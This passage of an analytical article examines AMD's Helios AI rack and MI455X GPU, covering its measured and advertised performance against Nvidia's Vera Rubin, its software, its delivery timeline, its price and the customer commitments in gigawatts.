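| FP4 matrix arithmetic | 20 petaflops | 40.26 petaflops | 50% |
| HBM bandwidth | 20 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 86% |
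| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 3.2 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 89% |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 190 GB/s | 200 to 600 GB/s | unclear |

For the arithmetic test, AMD multiplied matrices of the size and shape that suit the GPU best. This common practice shows the highest rate a program can reach on the hardware at the time. A real model also multiplies matrices of less suitable shapes and spends time on other operations. If all 72 GPUs ran at 20 petaflops at once, the rack would reach 1.44 exaflops, about half the headline figure.

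The result also matches the MI455X's peak rate in MXFP8, 20.13 petaflops. A customer who moves from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers expects twice the speed, but AMD published no 8-bit measurement, so the actual gain is unknown. AMD also did not say which kind of 4-bit scaling it used or why the rate reached only half the 4-bit peak. Immature software is one possible cause. The GPU may also have lowered its clock speed to stay within its power limit, which better software could only partly fix.

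AMD took the memory figure from a more realistic program, decoding with multi-head latent attention in FP8. This form of attention, developed by DeepSeek, compresses the KV cache so that the GPU has less to read. The figure is 86% of peak, which leaves little room for improvement.

The two results also change the balance between arithmetic and memory. At the measured rates, a program needs

20 petaflops ÷ 20 TB/s = 1,000 operations per byte

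to keep the matrix units as busy as they were in AMD's test, compared with 1,730 at the peak rates. For weights in MXFP4, this corresponds to about 270 simultaneous users instead of 460. In practice, the MI455X becomes compute-bound sooner than its specifications suggest.

The share for the scale-out network depends on how many NICs AMD used and whether it counted one direction or both. Three NICs carry 300 GB/s in one direction, so 190 GB/s would be only 63%. But Shan and colleagues describe two NICs per GPU as the normal configuration and the third as optional. Two NICs counted in one direction, or one NIC counted in both, carry 200 GB/s. The share would then be 95%, which is more plausible for large transfers.

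AMD calls the 20 petaflops the highest demonstrated computing rate of any accelerator on the market. StorageReview is sceptical because Nvidia's 4-bit results use a different format, and recommends comparing tokens per second at equal accuracy. AMD has made three such claims, and the evidence for them varies widely.

### The tenfold gain over the MI355X

In a product brief for Helios, AMD advertises a "10X performance increase" over the MI355X. The figure appears twice, with a different footnote each time.

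The first footnote describes a projection from 5 June 2025, more than a year before the launch. AMD's engineers had no finished MI400 GPU to test, so they estimated how fast MI400 GPUs would run a mixture-of-experts model divided among eight of them, with prompts of 2,000 and 16,000 tokens. They also estimated the speed of the matrix and attention steps of a training job.

The second footnote is for "10x Gen vs Gen performance" and compares the theoretical peak of 72 MI455X GPUs with that of only eight MI355X GPUs. This comparison is unequal, and it does not even produce a factor of ten:

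2,899 petaflops ÷ (8 × 10.1 petaflops) = 36.

GPU for GPU, the factor is four. The footnote therefore supports neither a tenfold gain for the rack nor one for the GPU.

The projection in the first footnote is also hard to explain from the hardware alone. Compared with the MI355X, the MI455X has 4 times the peak MXFP4 rate, 2.9 times the memory bandwidth and 3.3 times the scale-up bandwidth. A factor of eight is possible if the MI355X runs the model in 8-bit numbers and the MI455X runs it in 4-bit numbers. The rest would have to come from software or from a bottleneck that affects only the MI355X system.

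At the launch, AMD gave a range instead. XPU.pub reports that the MI455X runs DeepSeek V4 Flash 4 to 34 times as fast as the MI355X, with the largest gains at high speeds per user. The same machine can usually serve many users slowly or a few quickly. As the required speed per user rises, the older system approaches its limit and its total output falls toward zero, so the newer system's relative advantage can become very large. Operators who serve as many users as possible at moderate speed can expect a factor closer to 4.

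### Kimi K2 and 30% more tokens per dollar

AMD also claims that Helios outperforms Vera Rubin NVL72 when running Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. StorageReview reports the lead as 10–15% more tokens per second per GPU and attributes it to AMD's "internal tests", but Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* correctly describes the comparison as based on modeling.

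According to the footnotes to its launch statement, AMD modeled Helios's performance in July 2026 with prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 8,000, at low, medium and high speeds per user. It compared the result with Nvidia's published figures, which were also modeled. Nobody ran Kimi K2 on either rack for this comparison. The result is believable because it lies between Helios's 6% advantage in memory bandwidth and its 50% advantage in capacity. But an estimate based on specifications tends to reproduce the differences between the two racks' specifications. It leaves out problems the engineers did not expect, such as slow routines or an overloaded GPU.

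The claim of "up to 30% more tokens per dollar" adds a second estimate, the hourly price of a GPU. AMD projected the prices from market conditions. The number of tokens per dollar is the throughput divided by the price, so the claims together imply what AMD assumed:

1.10 ÷ 1.30 = 0.85 and 1.15 ÷ 1.30 = 0.88.

For the advertised 30% gain to hold, an hour on an MI455X would have to cost 12–15% less than an hour on a Rubin GPU. At equal prices, the advantage would shrink to the 10–15% from throughput, and if Nvidia or a cloud provider cut its price by 15%, most of the gain would disappear. TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* treats the 30% as directional until someone benchmarks the systems in production.

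### The DeepSeek-R1 run of October 2026

The best evidence for Helios's speed is a test that AMD Performance Labs ran in October 2026. Peddie reports that the MI455X generated 21,333 tokens per second per GPU with DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. AMD followed the Offline setup of MLPerf Inference, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons.

AMD compared this with Nvidia's entry for Vera Rubin NVL72 in MLPerf Inference v6.1, which MLCommons published in September. The entry, listed in Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, gives 1,183,327 tokens per second for 72 GPUs:

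1,183,327 ÷ 72 = 16,435 tokens per second per GPU

21,333 ÷ 16,435 = 1.30.

AMD's claim of up to 30% higher throughput is therefore arithmetically correct. It is also the only one of the three claims based on a real model running on real hardware.

However, AMD ran the test itself and did not submit the result to MLPerf. To get an official result in the Closed Division, which Nvidia entered, a company must use the prescribed model, meet an accuracy target and let other participants review its submission. For DeepSeek-R1, the answers must be at least 99% as accurate as those of the 16-bit model. This rule stops companies from gaining speed with number formats too coarse to meet that target. Peddie advises buyers to check the precision, configuration and software of both systems before they apply the result to their own services.

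AMD also published results only for Offline, the easiest of the three scenarios, in which the system receives all requests at once and can process them in any order. In the Server scenario, requests arrive over time. The first token must appear within 2 seconds, and later tokens may take at most 80 milliseconds each on average. The Interactive scenario tightens these limits to 1.5 seconds and 15 milliseconds. The table gives tokens per second per GPU, calculated from Nvidia's listed totals.

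| DeepSeek-R1 | Offline | Server | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI455X, AMD's own test | 21,333 | not published | not published |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 16,435 | 16,332 | 9,066 |
| GB300 NVL72, Nvidia's previous generation | 9,393 | 7,042 | 3,612 |

Rubin loses less than 1% of its speed between the Offline and Server scenarios, while the GB300 loses 25%. If Helios also lost 25%, it would generate 16,000 tokens per second per GPU in the Server scenario, slightly fewer than Rubin, but if it lost as little as Rubin, it would keep its 30% lead. It is not possible to tell from the Offline result which is closer to the truth, so that result is most useful to customers who process large batches of text without anyone waiting for the answers.

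Timing also favored AMD, because software for a new GPU can improve quickly. Nvidia's Rubin entries are previews, a category for systems that are not yet generally available, and MLCommons had published them by 16 September. AMD ran its test in October. A fair comparison would use results that both companies submitted to the same round.

The run also shows how little the 2.9 exaflops determines the speed of a model. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter:

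2 × 37 billion × 21,333 = 1.6 petaflops.

That is 4% of the MI455X's peak rate. Attention and prompt processing add to it, but even three times as much arithmetic would be only 12%. The same calculation for Rubin gives 3.5% of its dense peak, so the low share is not specific to AMD. Both GPUs spend most of their time on other work, such as reading memory and exchanging data, or waiting for other GPUs in the system.

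### Reviewed and independent results

AMD took part in MLPerf Inference v6.1 with its older GPU, the MI355X. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* describes results from AMD and its partners for five models, mostly with eight GPUs per system and in one case with 72.

HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs came first with DeepSeek-R1 in both the Offline and Server scenarios. Nvidia's largest entry used 288 GPUs, so this says little about the speed of a single GPU. It does, however, allow a rough check of the tenfold claim. To beat Nvidia's best Offline total, the cluster needed at least

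2,705,130 ÷ 512 = 5,280 tokens per second per GPU.

The 21,333 tokens per second that AMD measured on the MI455X is at most four times as much, so a tenfold increase is not achievable in this scenario, at least with the October software. The ratio is consistent with the lower end of AMD's range for DeepSeek V4 Flash and with the fourfold increase in peak rate.

CoreWeave, a cloud provider and Nvidia customer, published its own measurements of Vera Rubin and claimed ten times as many tokens per megawatt as with Nvidia's Blackwell generation. CoreWeave has an interest in the result because it rents out these racks, but it ran the machine outside Nvidia's laboratories. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* adds results on AgentX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark for AI agents. Nvidia measured these itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them when Nvidia published them.

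No comparable measurement of Helios appears to be public as of early December 2026, although five large customers have racks running. MLCommons published this year's two rounds of inference benchmark results in April and September, so a reviewed Helios result may not appear before spring 2027.

### How far ROCm decides the result

ROCm is AMD's software for programming its GPUs. It includes a compiler, which translates programs into GPU instructions, and libraries of ready-made routines, called kernels, for common steps such as matrix multiplication and communication. The kernels determine how data moves through the chip and how often the matrix units sit idle.

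Software can affect speed much more than the differences between Helios and Nvidia's rack do. When DeepSeek V4 came out in 2026, it ran very slowly on the MI355X at first. AMD (2026) reports that its engineers made it more than 100 times as fast in less than a month on the same GPUs, citing InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' open-source benchmark. The speedup was so large mostly because the model started out slow, as it used a new kind of attention for which AMD had no fast kernels yet. Still, a customer who wants to run a new model in the week of its release can run into the same problem.

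Improvements to working software are smaller but still considerable. AMD claims that ROCm.AI, which it announced in July, averages 3.3 times the inference speed and 2.4 times the training speed of ROCm 7 on the same hardware. ROCm.AI includes Hyperloom, a program that rewrites and tests kernels without human help. StorageReview describes a demonstration in which Hyperloom increased the throughput of one model, MiniMax M3, by 38%, which is more than Helios's 30% lead in the DeepSeek-R1 run.

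Nvidia's software also keeps improving. Nvidia reports that in April 2026 the GB300 generated up to 2.7 times as many tokens with DeepSeek-R1 in the Server scenario as in its first MLPerf results six months earlier. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports software gains of up to 1.6 times between the April and September rounds. A lead of 10–30% can therefore disappear or double by the next round.

Based on AMD's July measurements, better kernels could speed up memory reads by at most 17% and scale-up transfers by about 13% before reaching peak bandwidth. They could in theory double the speed of matrix multiplication. But the DeepSeek-R1 run used only a small part of the arithmetic rate, so most of the possible gain probably lies in scheduling: grouping requests well, distributing experts evenly and computing while data is in transit.

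AMD started this work on the MI455X at a disadvantage because the new instruction set requires separate kernels. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's programmers also lacked GPUs to test on. AMD wanted automatic nightly tests of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, to run on the MI455X by the July launch, but the tests slipped to October. Without them, a software change that slows down the new GPU or makes it give wrong answers can go unnoticed until a customer finds it.

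AMD was adding 2,000 MI355X GPUs for its developers in July and planned to add 6,000 older GPUs later in the year. Shan and colleagues estimate that even then it would have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia gives its developers. They expect coding agents to make the shortage worse, since each agent needs GPUs to test what it writes. They now give AMD a "great chance of success" if it solves the shortage and its problems with rack production, whereas their first article on AMD's software put the company's chance of catching up with Nvidia at zero.

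The largest customers depend less on AMD's progress because they can write their own kernels. According to Shan and colleagues, Tom Brown, who leads computing at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model over a weekend to get Anthropic's internal inference software running on AMD hardware. A company without such engineers has to use vLLM or SGLang as they are, and its results on Helios will depend much more on how well AMD has tested that software.

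## From preview to first deliveries

At CES, Su promised that Helios would launch later in 2026, and AMD launched it on 23 July. A launch can be little more than an announcement, and customers care about when racks arrive and start running workloads. Reports on Helios often merge several dates into one.

| Milestone | Date | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Product launch | 23 July 2026 | AMD |
| Volume shipments of the MI455X | third quarter of 2026 | Su, to financial analysts |
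| First racks running customers' work | by 3 November 2026 | Su, and Meta for its own racks |
| Sale through server makers | expected in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Su, to financial analysts |

AMD had also promised more than a launch and a few working racks. In a 2025 statement quoted by the technology news site The Stack, Su said that work with customers and server makers would "enable large-scale deployments next year".

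### From the launch to the first running racks

AMD (2026) described Helios as "now in production" in its launch statement. The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reports that Su called it "full production" on stage but said shipments would start at the end of the third quarter. The statements are compatible because factories start work well before the first delivery.

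Before the launch, Wccftech's *AMD Has Begun Sampling MI450 GPUs* reported that AMD was already sending out samples. (MI450 was a common name for this generation of GPUs, not a reference to the MI450X, which AMD added in November.) By the launch, Meta had begun testing workloads on Helios racks.

On 3 November, Su told analysts that AMD had shipped the MI455X "in volume" during the third quarter, which ended in September. If shipments started as late in the quarter as Su had said in July, AMD shipped that volume within a few weeks. A Helios rack also needs CPUs, switches and thousands of cables, so GPU shipments alone don't show that AMD had delivered complete racks. However, *AMD expands server CPU ambitions* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the call also covered the first revenue shipments of Helios systems, so AMD had sold at least some.

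Su listed Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as customers with racks online. Meta has confirmed this for its own racks. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* that Meta announced in late October that its first "Helion" racks were running. Helion is AMD's name for a different rack, which contains only CPUs. The name is probably a mistake for Helios, because Kovar reports that the first Helion systems were due to ship only in the fourth quarter, and Su named Meta as a Helios customer a week after Meta's announcement.

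Su said these customers were "running their latest models and workloads", which could mean serving paying users or testing the machine with real models. Testing is more likely for Meta, given the Reuters report of early testing that 박 cited in November.

### The reported delay to 2027

Some articles state that AMD will ship only engineering samples of Helios in 2026 and begin mass production in the second quarter of 2027. The Next Web's *AMD’s Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4* presents these dates as fact without citing a source. The article mentions a trade show in June, so it appeared months after AMD denied the delay.

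The dates come from *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report mainly about inference benchmarks. On 16 February 2026, the report predicted that "manufacturing delays" would hold back the rack. The Next Platform's *AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track* (2026) quotes the full sentence, which forecast "engineering samples and low volume production" for the second half of 2026, with mass production and the first "production tokens" by the second quarter of 2027. The Next Web left out the mention of low-volume production, which makes the delay sound worse than SemiAnalysis had predicted.

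Anush Elangovan, who leads AMD's software development, quickly responded on X that the assessment was wrong and that AMD was "on target for 2H 2026", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. But as HotHardware notes in *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch*, "shipments" can mean anything from early test chips to large-scale deliveries, and SemiAnalysis had also expected some production in 2026. AMD could therefore have met Elangovan's target even if SemiAnalysis was right.

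Forrest Norrod, who runs AMD's data center business, was more definite on a call with investors later that month, saying AMD was "highly confident" that it would produce Helios in large numbers before the end of 2026. The Next Platform also found it hard to believe that AMD would hide a serious delay from investors, since securities law requires companies to disclose such problems and AMD had mentioned none in its quarterly results on 3 February. It acknowledged, though, that a problem could have come up after that date.

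Several explanations for the delay circulated:

- Wccftech reported that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis blamed difficulties with TSMC's 2 nm process. These cannot have lasted long if AMD shipped the MI455X in volume by September.
- The Next Platform had heard rumors of overheating. Norrod replied that there was no significant thermal problem and that AMD had dealt with that risk "quite some time ago".
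- Tom's Hardware asked whether UALink was the cause, because Astera Labs expected UALink platforms to reach volume only in 2027. But the first Helios racks run UALink over Ethernet and do not need UALink switches.

In July, Shan and colleagues, also of SemiAnalysis, gave a better-supported account. They described rack production as slow and blamed the cables inside the trays, the retimers and the unreliable backplane. By the time Nvidia announced it had dropped such cables from its own trays, AMD could no longer redesign Helios. Although Nvidia's memory suppliers had also caused delays, Shan and colleagues expected Vera Rubin to generate tokens at scale before Helios did.

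The February forecast now looks too pessimistic about first use, since five customers had racks running two quarters before the predicted date. It could still be right about mass production. Norrod's promise of high volume in 2026 is also unconfirmed, because AMD has not said how many racks it has shipped.

### What the server makers have shipped

The largest cloud and AI companies can arrange deliveries directly with AMD and its manufacturers. Most other customers buy from server makers, so broad availability depends on the server makers. In November, according to Kovar, Su said that partners including HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro would start to ship Helios, and expected this to lead to many more deployments by the end of the year. AMD linked the start of these deliveries to rising production, so none of the four had begun regular shipments by 3 November.

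On 11 November, Supermicro (2026) announced that it was "now shipping" new AMD servers built around Venice CPUs. The announcement is not evidence that Supermicro has shipped a Helios rack.

A 2 December EconoTimes headline placed HPE "among first to ship" Helios. The article says only that HPE is slated to ship the racks, with Juniper's switch, and that their launch is scheduled for 2026, which leaves HPE less than a month to meet the schedule.

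AMD's list of server makers included Lenovo at the July launch, and Su added Dell in her November remarks. Neither company appears to have announced a Helios delivery by early December. A buyer who needs a rack from one of these four companies should ask for a written delivery date, because AMD's statements support only an expected start in the fourth quarter.

### Who builds a Helios rack

AMD designs the rack and its main chips but owns no factories to make them. TSMC makes the GPUs and CPUs, and Broadcom supplies the switch chips and retimers. Other companies assemble the racks from AMD's reference design.

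To design a whole rack, AMD needed engineers who had done it before. In August 2024, it agreed to buy ZT Systems, an American maker of servers and racks for large cloud companies, for $4.9 billion. AMD kept the engineers and sold the factories to Sanmina, a contract manufacturer, for $3 billion in the autumn of 2025. The Next Platform explains that AMD did not want to become a server manufacturer. It would also have competed with HPE, Dell and its other customers if it had.

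Doug Huang, a co-founder of ZT Systems who now leads AMD's data center platform engineering, described the development process to investors in February. Before TSMC had delivered any finished chips, the engineers tested the cooling with hot plates that had the same dimensions and heat output as the future CPUs and GPUs. Workers test each component, then the assembled rack. AMD also tests the shipping process to make sure a rack survives the journey to the data center.

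Much of this has to happen in parallel because a new generation of GPUs arrives every year. Huang called the factories "extensions to the labs". Engineers therefore risk finding some faults only after production has begun, when every change affects racks already on the assembly line. The backplane problems that Shan and colleagues reported in July fit this pattern, although hot plates could not have revealed them because the plates reproduce heat, not electrical signals.

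A manufacturer that helps turn a new design into a product is called a new product introduction partner. The Next Platform is "reasonably certain" that Sanmina has this role for Helios, because Sanmina now owns the factories where the ZT engineers used to build their racks. At the launch, AMD listed Sanmina and Wiwynn, a Taiwanese maker of cloud servers, as infrastructure partners, and Bull, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro as server makers. The server makers sell the rack under their own names and can add their own switches, software and maintenance contracts.

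### The reported price

A Helios rack costs $5 million to $5.5 million, according to *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse With MI455X* (Mujtaba, 2026), published on the hardware news site Wccftech three days before the launch. AMD's launch statement does not include a price, so the figure is unconfirmed. It works out to $69,000 to $76,000 per GPU, including each GPU's share of the CPUs, switches and cabinet.

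Mujtaba lists 256-core CPUs, while AMD's reference design has 96-core ones, but at AMD's list prices this changes the total price by only about 1%. Memory prices could change it much more, because a rack contains 31 TB of HBM4 and The Next Web reports that HBM prices have risen sharply.

A working cluster also costs more than its racks. Shan and colleagues estimate that the scale-out network costs about $8,000 per GPU, or $576,000 per rack, and much of that equipment sits outside the rack. The building, power supply and cooling are additional costs.

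The price matters least to AMD's largest customers, OpenAI and Meta, because they can also acquire AMD shares. OpenAI's contract includes an option to buy up to roughly 10% of AMD, and Meta has a similar arrangement. Shan and colleagues calculate that the shares could be worth up to 105% of what the two companies pay for their hardware. They would get the full amount only if they buy enough computing power and AMD's share price reaches $600. AMD's existing shareholders would then bear the cost of the racks, because the new shares would dilute theirs.

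### What a gigawatt means in racks

AI companies usually state their orders in gigawatts because electricity limits how much hardware they can run. At the upper end of its power range, a Helios rack draws 245 kW, so one gigawatt is enough for

1,000,000 kW ÷ 245 kW = 4,082 racks

4,082 × 72 = about 294,000 GPUs.

The figure of 4,082 racks assumes that all the power goes to Helios racks. If the gigawatt also covers cooling, power losses and supporting equipment, in the same proportions as in Schneider Electric's design, it is enough for only about 3,400. AMD did not specify in its launch statement whether the gigawatt includes this overhead. At the reported price, 4,082 racks would cost $20 billion to $22 billion.

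| Customer | Commitment | Agreed | Planned start | Racks at 245 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 GW | October 2025 | second half of 2026 | 24,500, if all were Helios |
| Anthropic | up to 2 GW | July 2026 | first half of 2027 | up to 8,200 |
| Meta | "gigawatt-scale" | no date in the launch statement | tests under way in July 2026 | not calculable |

The OpenAI figure comes from *Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, a summary of AMD's November 2025 earnings call that assigns all six gigawatts to the MI450 series. OpenAI will probably not buy six gigawatts of current-generation Helios racks. Its head of compute strategy, Sachin Katti, said at the July launch that OpenAI also planned to use the MI500, AMD's GPU for 2027. Katti expected to deploy Helios "at massive scale" from the end of 2026 and to speed up deployment during 2027.

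Anthropic's commitment of up to two gigawatts is easier to convert because AMD ties it to MI455X GPUs in Helios racks. Deliveries under the agreement begin in 2027, so the racks Anthropic had running by November 2026 were probably an early batch for preparing its software.

The same conversion does not work for Meta's plans, even with an exact number of gigawatts, because a rack of the smaller custom GPUs that make up most of its orders should draw much less power. Shan and colleagues report that TBD Lab, Meta's group for advanced AI models, has no interest in the custom version. Meta could therefore order more of the standard racks or buy Nvidia's.

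AMD also named Microsoft and Oracle as customers but gave no figures for either. According to Shan and colleagues, Microsoft had stopped buying AMD's AI GPUs after the MI300X because of unreliable memory and poor software. They expect OpenAI to be the main user of Microsoft's Helios racks. If so, adding Microsoft's purchases to OpenAI's total could count some racks twice.

AMD helps finance some of its customers. It has agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and, according to Wheatley, put $1 billion into Meta's latest share offering. Anthropic's two gigawatts of Helios racks would cost $41 billion to $45 billion at the reported price, so AMD's investment would cover at most about an eighth of the bill. Even so, the order is weaker evidence of demand than one placed without AMD's support.

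HPE's $1.2 billion order from Vultr is small by comparison. That amount would buy at most 240 racks, or about 59 MW. The actual number is lower because the order also includes networking equipment.

### The missing number of racks

AMD has not published how many Helios racks it has shipped, how many are running, or how much revenue they bring in. Su said that five customers have their first racks online, which could mean five racks or several hundred.

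AMD's revenue forecast gives a rough idea of the scale. AMD expects total revenue to rise from $13.4 billion in the third quarter to about $17 billion in the fourth. If the whole $3.6 billion increase came from Helios racks at the reported price, AMD would sell about 660 to 720 more racks than in the third quarter. These additional racks would draw at most 0.18 GW.

The actual number of racks could be lower because sales of server CPUs are growing too. It could be higher if Helios replaces sales of older GPUs or if AMD receives less than the full price of a rack that another company builds. The calculation can only distinguish hundreds of racks from tens of thousands.

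Plans for 2027 are far larger. On the November call, an analyst asked about roughly 3 GW of AMD deployments expected that year, and Su replied that AMD already knew which data centers the GPUs would go to. If all of them were in Helios racks, AMD's partners would have to build

3 × 4,082 = 12,246 racks in a year, or about 34 a day.

Each day's racks would need about 2,400 GPUs and 29,000 stacks of HBM4. Their switch trays would contain about 350,000 flyover cables. The total would be somewhat lower if the 3 GW includes cooling, and some of the power will probably go to Meta's smaller GPUs or to the MI500.

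In October, Su met TSMC and other suppliers in Taiwan, and said afterwards that AMD would substantially increase its supply in 2027. Wheatley quotes Su as saying that AMD has secured wafers, packaging, memory and other key components. AMD needs these to build 12,000 racks a year, but having them does not speed up assembly and testing, which Shan and colleagues identified in July as the bottleneck.
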